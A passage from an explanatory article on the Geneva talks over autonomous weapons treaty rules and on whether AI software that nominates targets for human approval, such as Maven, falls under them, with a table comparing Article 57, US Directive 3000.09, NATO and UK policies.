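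The published counts of supporters measure different things. In September, Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions, counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 70 of them parties to the convention. It also counted 130 states that had at some point supported a binding instrument in general. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Support was broad by every count, but it could not overcome a veto.

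Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. The new mandate goes further than another round of general discussion because the group must now draft an instrument. However, a government that dislikes the draft can still insist that it remain voluntary.

### When software nominates and a person approves

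Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a network like Maven. If an officer has to approve each target, a person has intervened, and the system seems to fall outside the Geneva definition.

The chair's explanation of paragraph 25 on the last day supports this conclusion. According to a United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a specific group of targets that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined" and a class of targets from which the system chooses. The definition still covers a system that chooses within a class.

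The definition covers a drone that a commander sends to attack any launchers it finds in a valley, because the drone chooses targets within a class. If an officer instead studies a video, picks out six trucks and sends the drone to attack those six, people have determined the group. If software picks out the six trucks and the officer approves the list in 20 seconds, the officer has formally selected the targets, but it is hard to argue that the officer determined them in the same sense. The chair's explanation does not settle how much work a person must do before a choice counts as their own.

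Sari warns that the definition could also cover too much. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which would have included a launcher that a missile needs to fire but excluded a weather station that only helps the crew. The adopted wording requires only that components operate together. In a network, the sensor that finds a target and the program that checks it may change from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to say in advance which combination forms the weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

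The answer also affects legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name, obliges states to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Sari warns that sensors and software that are not themselves weapons might need such a review only because they could feed a targeting cycle that includes an autonomous weapon. He does not think this broad reach is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether governments intended it.

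The table compares the rules. The last row refers to NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, which its members adopted in 2021.

| Rule or policy | When it applies | Does it cover a program that nominates targets for a person to approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | In any attack by a party to the protocol | Yes, through the people who plan or decide |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | To autonomous weapons that are not exempt | No, if the person keeps the decision to select |
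| The Geneva elements | To systems that can attack without a person's intervention | Probably not, though the wording is disputed |
| Anthropic's limit on weapons | To fully autonomous weapons | No |
| NATO's AI principles | To allies' use of AI in defence | Yes, but as a political commitment |

### Whether to extend the rules

The best reason to extend limits on autonomous weapons to programs that nominate targets for human approval is that the same mistake can kill the same people in both cases. The ICRC gives the example of a bus, which its proposal would bar an autonomous weapon from attacking because a bus is not military by nature. The ban would not apply if a program nominated the bus from an image taken that morning and a tired officer approved it in the afternoon. A force could even avoid the stricter rules by adding a quick approval and changing nothing else.

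Some of the draft's requirements, such as traceability and testing in realistic conditions, would be at least as useful for decision-support software as for weapons.

Opponents of an extension can reply that Article 57 already applies to the officer's decision, whatever software the officer used. They can add that decision-support software includes maps, translation and weather forecasts, and that a legal review of every update could delay corrections that protect civilians. Reclassifying all of it as weaponry would also make the talks in Geneva harder, since governments have not agreed on binding rules even for weapons that attack by themselves.

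These objections apply more to broadening the definition of a weapon than to regulating targeting decisions. Governments could write separate duties that begin when software nominates a person or object for attack, and exempt general planning tools. A force would have to show the approving officer the date and source of the evidence, limit nominations to the number its staff can review, and keep a record for investigators. Article 57 provides the legal basis for such duties but does not specify them.

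NATO and Britain offer partial precedents. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover AI in general, so an officer's approval does not exempt an ally from them, but they set no review times or penalties.

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which leaves much the same gap as the US directive. In 2024 its defence ministry issued a separate instruction on dependable AI that applies across defence and assigns responsibility for managing each system's risks. A government can therefore regulate advisory software without first deciding whether it is a weapon, though a ministry can change its own instructions.
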